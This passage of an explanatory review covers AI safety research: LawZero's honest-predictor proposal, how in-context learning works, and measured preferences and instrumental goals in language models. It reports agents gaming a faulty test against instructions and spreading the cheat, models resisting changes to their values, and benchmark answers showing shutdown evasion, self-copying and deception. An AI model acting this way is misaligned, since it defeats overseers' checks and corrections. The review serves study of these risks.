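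Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues prefer a different question in *The Scientist AI*, an overview from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero. They ask how likely the event is if the system outputs *q*. The questioner, not the system, chooses *q*. For the first bank, the right answers are 0.2 when *q* is 0, 0.6 when *q* is 1, and 1/3 when *q* is 1/3. Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem. One difficulty is that people usually see only one announcement about an event, so the data don't show how other announcements would have affected it.

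Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn these ideas into requirements for training and use:

1. Developers separate established facts from claims. If a Flat Earth group wrote that the Earth accelerates upward, the data record that the group wrote it, not that it is true.
2. When explaining why someone made a claim, the system has to consider whether the claim is true. This trains it to estimate truth and not just to imitate what people write.
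3. The loss is zero only if every answer equals the probability that follows from the data and the system's starting assumptions.
4. Nobody may reward or select a version because of what its answers bring about, including its accuracy after release. Later outcomes can enter only the data for a new training run.
5. A separate program looks for a *q* that remains the system's estimate once *q* is announced. If there are several, it chooses by written rules, for example by preferring the one with less predicted harm. It withholds an answer that would raise the predicted odds of harm too much.

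The fourth rule would keep the first bank's predictor at 1/3, and the fifth would pick 5% for the second bank. But the fourth may be hard to enforce over several generations of a product. If developers abandon a design because its forecasts turned out badly in use, they are selecting for consequences even if every training run follows the rule.

Bengio and colleagues also define mathematically what it means to have no stake in outcomes. In one of their examples, a marker moves left or right along a line, one step at a time. Whatever probability between 1/4 and 3/4 the predictor gives for a step to the right becomes the actual probability. The predictor could therefore steer the marker to +5 by forecasting 3/4 whenever the marker is left of +5 and 1/4 whenever it is right of +5. The definition rules this out because it requires the predictor to treat mirror-image positions alike. If the predictor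 pushes the marker right at −3, it has to push it left equally hard at +3, but steering to +5 would mean pushing right at both. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the definition still allows steering toward 0. A marker that stays near 0 is easier to predict, so the definition doesn't exclude every way of making the world more predictable.

### How strong the safety theorem is

The 2026 paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would substantially raise the odds of a specified harm even with the checks in place. The theorem groups all possible predictors by their loss. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group when the parameters are random, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. If *R* is one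 in a billion and *C* is 1,000, that probability is at most one in a million.

The proof is short, because the bound holds in each group and therefore on average. Showing that *C* and *R* are small is harder, and nobody can compute either one. To suggest why *R* might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 conversation turns each. The predictor that checks its replies would have to make 10,000 wrong judgements. If each had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

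Real errors are seldom independent. A predictor that underrates slow emotional harm could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but when errors are correlated, the example gives little reason to think that *R* is tiny. The argument that training gives no incentive to cause harm seems considerably stronger than the argument from rarity.

LawZero's short-term plan is further from these conditions because it adapts existing language models to check the actions of other AI systems. LawZero's *Research* describes a study in which researchers masked the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, or added noise to it, while the models processed one sentence. The models could identify that sentence. Developers sometimes use such masking during training, so a deceptively aligned model might be able to distinguish training from use.

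### Agents built from predictors

A predictor without goals can still become part of a system that has them. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that a user could repeatedly ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and carry out the answers. Bengio himself now intends to build an agent from the predictor. In April 2026 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that one can ask the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions accordingly.

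Such an agent plans by predicting consequences as far ahead as the user's goal requires, and changing the question gives it a new goal. It therefore meets several premises of the expected-utility arguments, although people could read its goals. It also needs a much more reliable predictor than answering separate questions does. Suppose the predictor mistakes one in 10,000 harmful plans for a safe one. If a program searches a million plans and half are harmful, about 50 harmful plans will pass the check. If harmful shortcuts achieve the user's goal more reliably, the program may well choose one of those 50.

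The 2026 theorem doesn't cover agents built on the predictor. Bengio and colleagues add that training the predictor on feedback from its actions would again push it to steer the world, which they are trying to prevent. Yet companies use such training because it makes agents more capable, so a developer who avoids it may fall behind.

Bengio expects honest predictors to be at least as capable as current systems. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the approach if it were true. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they already do. Funding is another obstacle, because training a leading model from scratch in this way would cost billions of dollars and LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors.

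Using the predictor only to check other companies' agents avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to give up building agents. But Bengio and colleagues say the checker must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero would still have to keep pace with the leading companies or persuade one of them to train the predictor.

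## In-context learning

A language model can learn a new task while its weights stay fixed. Given the prompt "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →", a good model answers 6, even if nobody trained it on that task. This ability, *in-context learning*, became widely known with GPT-3 in 2020. In-context learning complicates any argument that a system is safe because of how developers trained it, since the system keeps learning after training ends.

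A network can learn without changing its weights. The weights determine how it processes a prompt, and that processing can itself be a learning procedure. The network then stores what it learns in its activations instead of its weights.

### One attention step as one gradient step

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed how to set the weights of a single attention layer so that it performs one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. The layer uses *linear attention*, which weights each example by its match with the query, without the exponentials of standard attention.

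Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3. An ordinary learner could fit a line *y* = *wx*, starting from *w* = 0, with the loss

*L*(*w*) = ½(*w* − 2)² + ½(2*w* − 4)².

The slope at *w* = 0 is −(1 × 2) − (2 × 4) = −10. With a step size of 0.1, *w* moves to 1, so the learner predicts 3 × 1 = 3.

The attention layer never computes *w*. It multiplies the query by each example's input, uses the result to weight that example's output, adds these up and multiplies by 0.1:

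0.1 × [(3 × 1) × 2 + (3 × 2) × 4] = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3.

The answers agree for any set of examples, because both calculations multiply the same numbers in a different order.

The correct answer is 6, so one step is not enough. More layers can take more steps. Since the network doesn't store *w*, each layer subtracts what the line already predicts from the examples' y-values. After the first step, the examples become (1, 1) and (2, 2). The next layer does the same calculation with these and adds 1.5 to the prediction, making it 4.5. A second step of ordinary gradient descent moves *w* to 1.5, which also gives a prediction of 4.5.

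The first step also follows Hebb's rule if we treat each example's target as the neuron's output, because the change in *w* is then 0.1 times output times input. The second step uses the error in place of the target, and plain Hebbian learning has no error term.

Training can also produce this solution. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten examples each. Its error matched that of one gradient step with the best step size, even on inputs larger than any in training. After a simple rescaling, the learned weights closely matched the hand-built ones. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for data of this kind, the single linear attention layer with the lowest training loss performs exactly one gradient step.

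Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also transformed the inputs between steps. The learned update can even differ from the direction of steepest descent. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) studied a linear transformer with two layers that share their weights. With two-dimensional inputs, the best update only rescales the gradient when there are fewer than 15 examples, but also rotates it when there are 15 or more.

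These networks were trained directly on regression problems, so it isn't very surprising that they learned regression. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers only to predict the next item in sequences of numbers. Each sequence followed its own hidden rule, so memorizing one rule would not have helped. The first layer learned to pair each item with the one before it, which turned the prompt into a set of training examples. Later layers fitted a linear model to these pairs. As the context grew, the errors of a standard seven-layer transformer fell almost exactly as they would with seven steps of an improved gradient method.

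The same networks could then solve regression problems given as lists of examples, but imperfectly. In the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, the real examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. The networks treated every pair of neighbours as an example, including 2 → 2 and 4 → 3. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that this is one reason a model's errors sometimes rise after the first few examples before they fall.

### Rival accounts

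Besides gradient descent, another explanation of in-context learning is Bayesian inference. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a model infers which task the examples have in common. Training documents usually stick to a topic and style, so a model that predicts them well has to infer what kind of document it is reading. It can infer the task from a list of examples in the same way. Suppose a model has learned two tasks, "double the number" and "add one", and assigns them equal probability. The example 1 → 2 fits both tasks, but 2 → 4 fits only doubling, so the model answers 6 when it is then given 3.

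Xie and colleagues found in-context learning in small transformers and in LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one item at a time, without attention. In-context learning therefore doesn't require attention.

An *induction head* is a circuit of two attention layers that finds earlier occurrences of the current item and copies what came next. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later says "Ada", the circuit predicts "Lovelace". With numbers, it averages the outputs of the examples, giving more weight to examples that match the query more closely. If the example outputs are 2 and 4 and the query is 3, one version gives the 4 a weight of 95% and the 2 a weight of 5%, so it outputs 3.9. It can't output 6, because an average of 2 and 4 can't exceed 4.

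A fourth account treats the prompt as a temporary change to the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that removing examples from a prompt leaves the output unchanged if the weights after the attention layer are adjusted in a particular way. Suppose attention passes on the value 2 without the examples and 3 with them, and the next weight is 4. With the examples, the result is 3 × 4 = 12. Without them, a weight of 6 would give the same result, 2 × 6 = 12, so the examples act like an increase in the weight from 4 to 6. The network never computes this new weight, and a different query may need a different change.

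| Account | What the network does with the examples | Answer for 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | Moves a line toward them | 3 |
| Induction head | Averages the outputs, favouring good matches | 3.9 |
| Bayesian inference | Works out which known task they come from | 6 |
| Implicit weight change | Acts as if its weights were different | Any |

The last account fits every answer because it redescribes whatever the network does. Dherin and colleagues also write the successive weight changes as gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additive changes can be written this way if the loss may differ at each step, so an objective chosen this way gives us very little information. They recover ordinary least-squares learning for linear attention, but only with specially chosen weights.

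Experiments can test the Bayesian account. If a Bayesian gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and seeing one more head would raise this to 60%, then seeing one more tail must lower it to 40%. Otherwise the Bayesian could predict which way their own opinion will move. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate this requirement, known as the martingale property. This counts against exact Bayesian inference, but the models could still be approximating it.

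Gradient descent can be such an approximation. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies sequences in which each item depends on one of several earlier positions, and the network has to infer how much each position matters. The paper proves that a three-layer transformer can do this with one step of *mirror descent*, a gradient method that suits probabilities, and that the result approximates the Bayesian answer. Transformers trained from scratch learned something very similar. In a case like this, the network uses gradient descent to reach roughly the answer that Bayesian inference would give.

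### Do the toy results describe language models?

Much of the evidence that in-context learning works by gradient descent comes from small networks that do regression with linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their 2022 findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

Later work has removed some of the simplifications. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained standard attention layers to classify points. The layers still learned a form of gradient descent, with a step size that depends on how many examples lie near the query. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, Zhang and Cao (2026) proved that each layer of a standard-attention transformer can perform one rescaled gradient step on a loss defined by the prompt. They also proved that training a single layer to imitate one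 gradient step produces a layer that performs such a step.

Results from real language are harder to reconcile with the view that in-context learning works like gradient descent. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones often lowers a language model's accuracy only modestly. A learner that fitted those labels by gradient descent should do much worse. The examples may mainly show the model which task to do and what form the answer should take. The review also cites a comparison of several language models in which the larger ones relied mostly on attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task, and less on induction heads.

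Rød and colleagues' own experiments show that a model can have trouble switching tasks within a prompt. They gave small transformers examples of a linear function followed by examples of a quadratic one. The more linear examples came first, the worse the quadratic predictions were, and additional quadratic examples helped less and less. No training prompt had switched tasks halfway, so training did little to teach the networks to discard old evidence.

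It therefore seems likely that language models learn from prompts in several ways, and that no single toy result describes them all.

### Four circuits in one network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that a single small design can learn in several ways. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from *Markov chains*, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each training sequence came from one of *K* chains, and every chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities.

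A network can predict these sequences by generalizing or by memorizing, and in either case it can use single states or neighbouring pairs. Suppose it has read A B A B A C A.

- **Generalizing from single states.** The network counts how often each state has appeared. A makes up four of the seven, so it gives A a probability of 57%.
- **Generalizing from pairs.** It counts what has followed the current state. B followed A twice and C followed it once, so it gives B 67% and C 33%. An induction head does this.
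- **Memorizing with single states.** It uses the frequencies to guess which training chain produced the sequence, then recalls that chain's table.
- **Memorizing with pairs.** It identifies the chain from the transitions, which is more reliable, and again recalls the table.

All four strategies count as in-context learning because the network adjusts its predictions to the input sequence. But only the generalizing ones work on a chain that was not in the training set.

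Different circuits carry out these strategies. To memorize with pairs, the network turns each neighbouring pair into a list of numbers and averages these lists into a *task vector*, which identifies the chain. Later parts of the network use this vector to recall the right table. When Gibson and colleagues replaced one sequence's task vector with another's, the network's predictions followed the second sequence's chain.

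The networks' strategy depended on the diversity of the training data. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains went on to memorize, while those trained on more abruptly formed an induction head and generalized. With up to about 7,000 chains, however, this generalization was temporary, and the networks went back to memorizing after enough training. Above that number, they seemed to generalize permanently.

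The lower threshold depends on how quickly the induction head forms relative to the memorization circuit. When Gibson and colleagues slowed learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network each chain's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold. Near 94 chains, some networks formed an induction head early and others never did, depending on their random starting weights. Two networks with the same design and training data can therefore respond very differently to an unfamiliar prompt.

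### What the inner process optimizes

Training a network to predict the next item is optimization, because it reduces a loss. Whether the trained network also optimizes while it runs depends on its circuits. A deep network that lowers its error on the examples layer by layer is close to a mesa-optimizer, which is the term von Oswald and colleagues use. A single layer that takes only one such step hardly searches. Induction heads, which count and copy, and memorizing circuits, which identify a task and retrieve a stored answer, don't improve a candidate solution step by step.

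Even where the search is real, its criterion is how well an internal model fits the prompt. This differs a little from the training objective, as the mispaired examples show, but the network can improve the fit only by changing its internal model, so the search doesn't favour some states of the world over others. Von Oswald and colleagues present their result as a concrete toy model of mesa-optimization and say that more work is needed outside controlled settings. The result is good evidence that ordinary prediction training can produce an inner optimizer, but poor evidence that the optimizer will have goals about the world.

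### Rewards and goals in the prompt

A model can learn from outcomes in context if its prompt records actions and rewards. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced *algorithm distillation*. The researchers recorded reinforcement-learning programs improving at many related tasks, then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history up to that point. Because the transformer had learned to imitate programs that were improving, it earned more reward over successive attempts at new tasks of the same kind, although its weights stayed fixed.

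Suppose the history shows that an agent pressed the left button twice and got nothing, then pressed the right button and got a reward. The recorded programs would usually press right next, so the transformer does too. If the reward later moves to the left button, pressing right no longer produces a reward, and a transformer that imitates the programs well eventually switches.

Jonathan Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to predict the best action instead of a learner's next action. In theory, if there is a 70% chance, given the history, that the right-hand of two buttons is the better one, such a network presses it about 70% of the time.

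Steven Byrnes doubts that a network could copy a learner and then keep improving without further training. These results show that an imitator can learn by trial and error within its context. But the tasks were small and similar to the training tasks, so the results don't show that an imitator could go far beyond the learners it copied.

In-context reinforcement learning meets more of the risk arguments' premises than in-context regression does. Training optimizes only for accurate imitation, but at run time the system steers toward reward and adjusts when circumstances change. Changing the rewards in its history changes which outcomes it steers toward. However, it doesn't necessarily plan. It may repeat what worked before without predicting consequences.

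A prompt can also supply a goal without mentioning rewards, by showing someone pursue one. Suppose a model is continuing the transcript of a negotiation and assigns a 90% chance that the negotiator is honest and a 10% chance that they are a bluffer. The negotiator then says something that a bluffer would say half the time and an honest person 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they are a bluffer rises to 85%, so an accurate imitator would now mostly continue as a bluffer. Real models may not follow this arithmetic closely, but it shows how a single line could greatly change a system's behavior.

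### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

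Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents who later saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

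Those agents were not randomly assigned to see a cheat, so the experiments with planted records give cleaner evidence. One planted cheat in the record more than doubled gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate, which went from 44% to 96%. The rate for gpt-5.6-terra rose from 17% to 58%, and gpt-4.1 showed the largest jump, from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

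The others may have copied because the record showed them a method that worked, or because they took it as a sign that cheating was allowed. Vaid found signs of both. In one test, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents also saw a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission seems to matter. But 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected, so permission is not the whole explanation. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so they weren't just repeating text as an induction head would.

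The habit carried over to new problems within a conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on the conversation itself.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. In smaller teams, warnings were much less effective after a cheat had been accepted. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

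Vaid's results show that a model's behavior can change drastically while its weights stay the same. But all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often such cheating would start and spread in ordinary use.

### What training can assure

A developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna agents one at a time would have seen a cheating rate of 7% and could easily have missed the 94% rate. Tests of a trained system cover only the contexts testers try, and other agents can create untested ones. Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during safety evaluations.

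In-context learning also makes imitation less reassuring. An accurate imitator of people would rarely accept a catastrophe, but the prompt helps determine which person it imitates. A system that picks up a goal from its prompt could also have behaved well throughout training because it didn't have that goal yet, whereas the deceptive-alignment argument supposes that the system had the goal and hid it.

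Training still matters, because it determines how a model responds to what it reads. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats as the other models and didn't copy them. But a model that behaves well in one context may behave badly in another. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Developers need evidence about how a model's behavior changes across many contexts, including ones where other agents break the rules and succeed.

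Gibson and colleagues' results suggest that a network that has memorized a few behaviours can only select among them, whereas one trained on very diverse data can learn a new rule from its prompt. If language models work similarly, the broad training that makes them useful also makes it harder to list in advance what they might do.

Behavior learned from a prompt is easier to remove than behavior stored in the weights. Developers can start a new conversation, delete a bad example or withhold the "accepted" label until code has passed hidden tests. But agents increasingly share long-term memories, and companies train new models on the output of old ones. A cheat that enters a shared memory can reach agents that never saw the original conversation, and one that enters a training set could end up in the next model's weights. Vaid leaves open whether this would produce lasting misalignment.

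## Preferences and goal pursuit measured in trained language models

Companies combine several of these ways of learning in their leading language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, describes the usual sequence. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text. It then learns to imitate good answers to requests, in *supervised fine-tuning*. In *preference tuning*, developers train it to give answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate more highly. Finally, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a program checks the results, and reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more likely. For models that reason or act as agents, developers often skip preference tuning.

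*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the central stage after pretraining and the one that takes the most computation. Reinforcement learning may still rely heavily on what the model learned by predicting text. In tests of 14 models before and after reinforcement learning, the earlier versions caught up once both had enough attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, so training can help a lot just by making a rare success common. The largest model tested had 35 billion parameters, though, and leading models may differ.

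No one ever gives the model a list of values for states of the world. Researchers have tried to find out from its choices whether it acquires one anyway.

### Fitting a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot". The model had to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model picked each one.

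They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which gives each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome Φ(1), or 84%, of the time. A good fit means that a single ranking explains most of the choices.

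The fit improved as models grew. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle like the one with the apple, banana and carrot, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

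GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were more opposed to having their own values changed later. They also tended to rank outcomes lower if those outcomes gave an AI coercive power, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple reading of instrumental convergence.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Their results match what the coherence arguments predict for capable agents, but imitation could produce the same pattern. They suspect that larger models' utilities resemble one another because the models' training text overlaps. Someone can also have consistent preferences without acting on them, as when a juror ranks the entries in a competition but does nothing to help the best one win.

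### Economic sense and irrelevant details

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on choices between investments described only by their expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. Every model got a perfect score for choosing an investment with a higher expected return and lower risk. Most models' preferences were also almost perfectly transitive, although Claude 4.5 Haiku scored only 0.857 out of 1 for transitivity.

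Their answers also depended on irrelevant details, such as the options' labels. When both investments were identical, an unbiased model would pick each label equally often, but nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means no bias. Adding a third option that was clearly worse than the others shifted the relative odds of choosing the first two, which violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (a different condition from the independence axiom). Such shifts usually changed the strength of a preference rather than its direction, so they would alter decisions mainly when two options were close.

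Buchanan and Foster removed most of the effect of position by averaging over both orders of the options, and Mazeika and colleagues did much the same. The coherent ranking therefore describes a model's average choices across orders, whereas a model in use receives its options in only one order.

For each model, Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility

*V* = *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²),

where *μ* is now the expected return in percent, *σ* is its standard deviation and *β* measures aversion to risk. Since *σ*² + *μ*² is the average squared return, *V* is the expected value of *r* − *βr*², where *r* is the return. The formula is therefore an expected utility in which each extra percent of return adds less than the last. All twelve models were risk-averse, but *β* ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one investment returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard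 deviation of 30%. With *β* at 0.0031, the second is better, by 8.8 to 4.6. With *β* at 0.0114, the first is better, by 3.6 to 0.1.

Buchanan and Foster used further training to set this attitude in a small Llama model. They chose two target values of *β*, and the model's choices closely matched both. So developers can retarget this kind of preference fairly easily, at least within one narrow task.

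A model's choice under uncertainty depends on its probability estimates as well as its preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for both its probabilities and its decision, then work out how bad each kind of error would have to be for its decisions to make sense. For example, if a model estimates a 20% chance that a patient has an illness and recommends treatment, its recommendation makes sense only if a missed case is at least four times as bad as needless treatment. If it recommends against treating an otherwise identical patient at 30%, no fixed weighting of the two errors can explain both recommendations.

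Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that making a model pick one of two options confuses its real preferences with effects of the question's format. The difficulty with completeness arises again here, because a model that has no view must still choose an option.

### Do preferred outcomes motivate?

If a model cares about the outcomes it ranks highly, it should work harder to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first fitted utilities using Mazeika and colleagues' method, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

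The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, if the piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving the lives of people from a certain country. Each model did every task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for one from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces without seeing the promised outcomes.

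Across 8,400 pairs, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time when ties were excluded, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. But the models had room to improve, and the judges could detect improvement. When the researchers urged a model to do well, its piece beat one written without the urging 76.8% of the time. Telling the model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%.

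Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the stakes were too small. Larger gaps in utility didn't improve the models' work, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome. Letting the models reason before writing an essay made no difference either.

However, the models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, and those pieces won only 40.5% of the time. A described consequence can therefore affect a model's work. Since Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, the drop in quality may be a mild form of refusal rather than a response to the model's own ranking.

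An expected-utility maximizer that cared about the ranked outcomes, and believed the offer, would have written better essays for the outcomes it preferred. The models may not have cared, or may not have believed that an essay would save anyone. In an online discussion of the study, *do llms have desires*, one participant conceded that an essay task with human lives at stake is hard to make realistic. Another pointed to separate research in which models' reported motivations matched their choices. The results for harmful causes suggest that the models didn't simply ignore the sponsor, but they are weak evidence that the models believed in it.

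Preferences appear to influence behaviour when a user asks for an opinion. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how five leading models ranked 72 organizations and other entities. All five recommended donations in nearly the same order as their rankings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. They also refused more often to advise on donations to entities they ranked low. The researchers then told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a given entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear effect. The researchers found no effect in longer tasks that required the model to act as an agent.

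Slama and colleagues investigated whether a model might deliberately underperform in pursuit of its own goals, which it could do only if its preferences affected its performance. Their results are mostly reassuring and fit an assistant that gives its opinion when asked and otherwise tries to do the task it is given. Such an assistant can have a coherent ranking of world states that has almost no effect on most of its work.

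*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used them to predict what the models would do in the last round of a game. Because no rounds followed, poor planning could not explain a wrong prediction. The predictions were still wrong, most consistently about how much money the model ended up with.

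### Does a goal explain the behaviour?

Researchers can also test whether a goal predicts a system's behaviour. The tests described earlier were built for much simpler systems than a language model. Orseau and colleagues tried theirs on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. In the "agent" explanations, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. The "device" explanations were about 10¹⁴ tables, each giving the triangle's next move based on its last move and what was in front of it. The triangle could change its goal partway through and still count as an agent if it did so rarely.

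A language model's immediate goal changes with nearly every request. MacDermott and colleagues point out that when a system takes instructions, the candidate goal has to include the instruction. The goal of doing what the current user asks may predict a chatbot's behavior very well even if no fixed ranking of outcomes does.

They also warn against scoring a language model on the text it writes, because a goal about the system's own actions is as uninformative as the goal that fits the twitching robot. Investigators need to score an outcome that the text affects, such as whether a program runs, and that outcome should be hard to achieve. In one experiment, an optimal agent's score fell as the researchers enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence of trying.

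By one of their theorems, an agent that can affect a distant result only through some nearer set of variables must appear at least as goal-directed toward those variables as toward the result. An agent working toward an outcome next week should therefore leave evidence of this in tomorrow's state of the world. But an agent that steers tomorrow's events need not be working toward any outcome next week.

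The calculation that gave the mouse a score of 0.19 out of 0.69 also shows how large the gap between preferences and behaviour is. A forecaster who knows that the piece written for the preferred outcome wins 51.2% of the time scores about 0.0003 better than random guessing. One who knows that urging wins 76.8% of the time scores about 0.15 better. This comparison is rough, because applying the measure fully would require running many policies in the same environment.

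### Before and after reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning on outcomes creates power-seeking, models should show more of it after that training. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues built a benchmark, *InstrumentalEval*, to test whether models trained this way are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 written scenarios covering behaviours such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deceiving people. Another model judges whether the tested model's answer shows the behaviour.

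Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through training, using copies its developers had released at many points. This avoided comparing finished models from different companies, which differ in many ways besides their training method.

| Stage | Answers showing instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
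| After preference tuning | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Of the 76 scenarios, 13 that had produced such behaviour after fine-tuning no longer did so in the final model, while three others began to. In a version with 32 billion parameters, the share of scenarios producing it also fell, from 35.5% after fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end of reinforcement learning. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training based on checking answers to mathematics and programming problems does little to encourage a model to seek resources or avoid shutdown. Penalties for departing from an earlier policy may also have limited what the model learned.

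The early rise is less certain than the later fall. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. The fall may have causes other than safer goals. The researchers cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (pieces of text), so if the later versions reasoned for longer, some may have reached the limit before proposing a plan. A model may also become less likely to write about a scheme without becoming less likely to carry one out.

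Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on wording. One scenario, about climate sceptics at a conference, includes a request for steps that people may not immediately notice, which is close to asking for deception. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short instruction to the end of each scenario. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed instrumental behaviour in 81.7% of its answers when told to protect its ability to finish the task, and in 2.8% when told to be open and obey overrides. Before instruction tuning, the same model's rates were 60.0% and 25.4%, so the tuning made it easier to push in either direction. Versions trained for longer reasoning were not consistently worse than ordinary ones.

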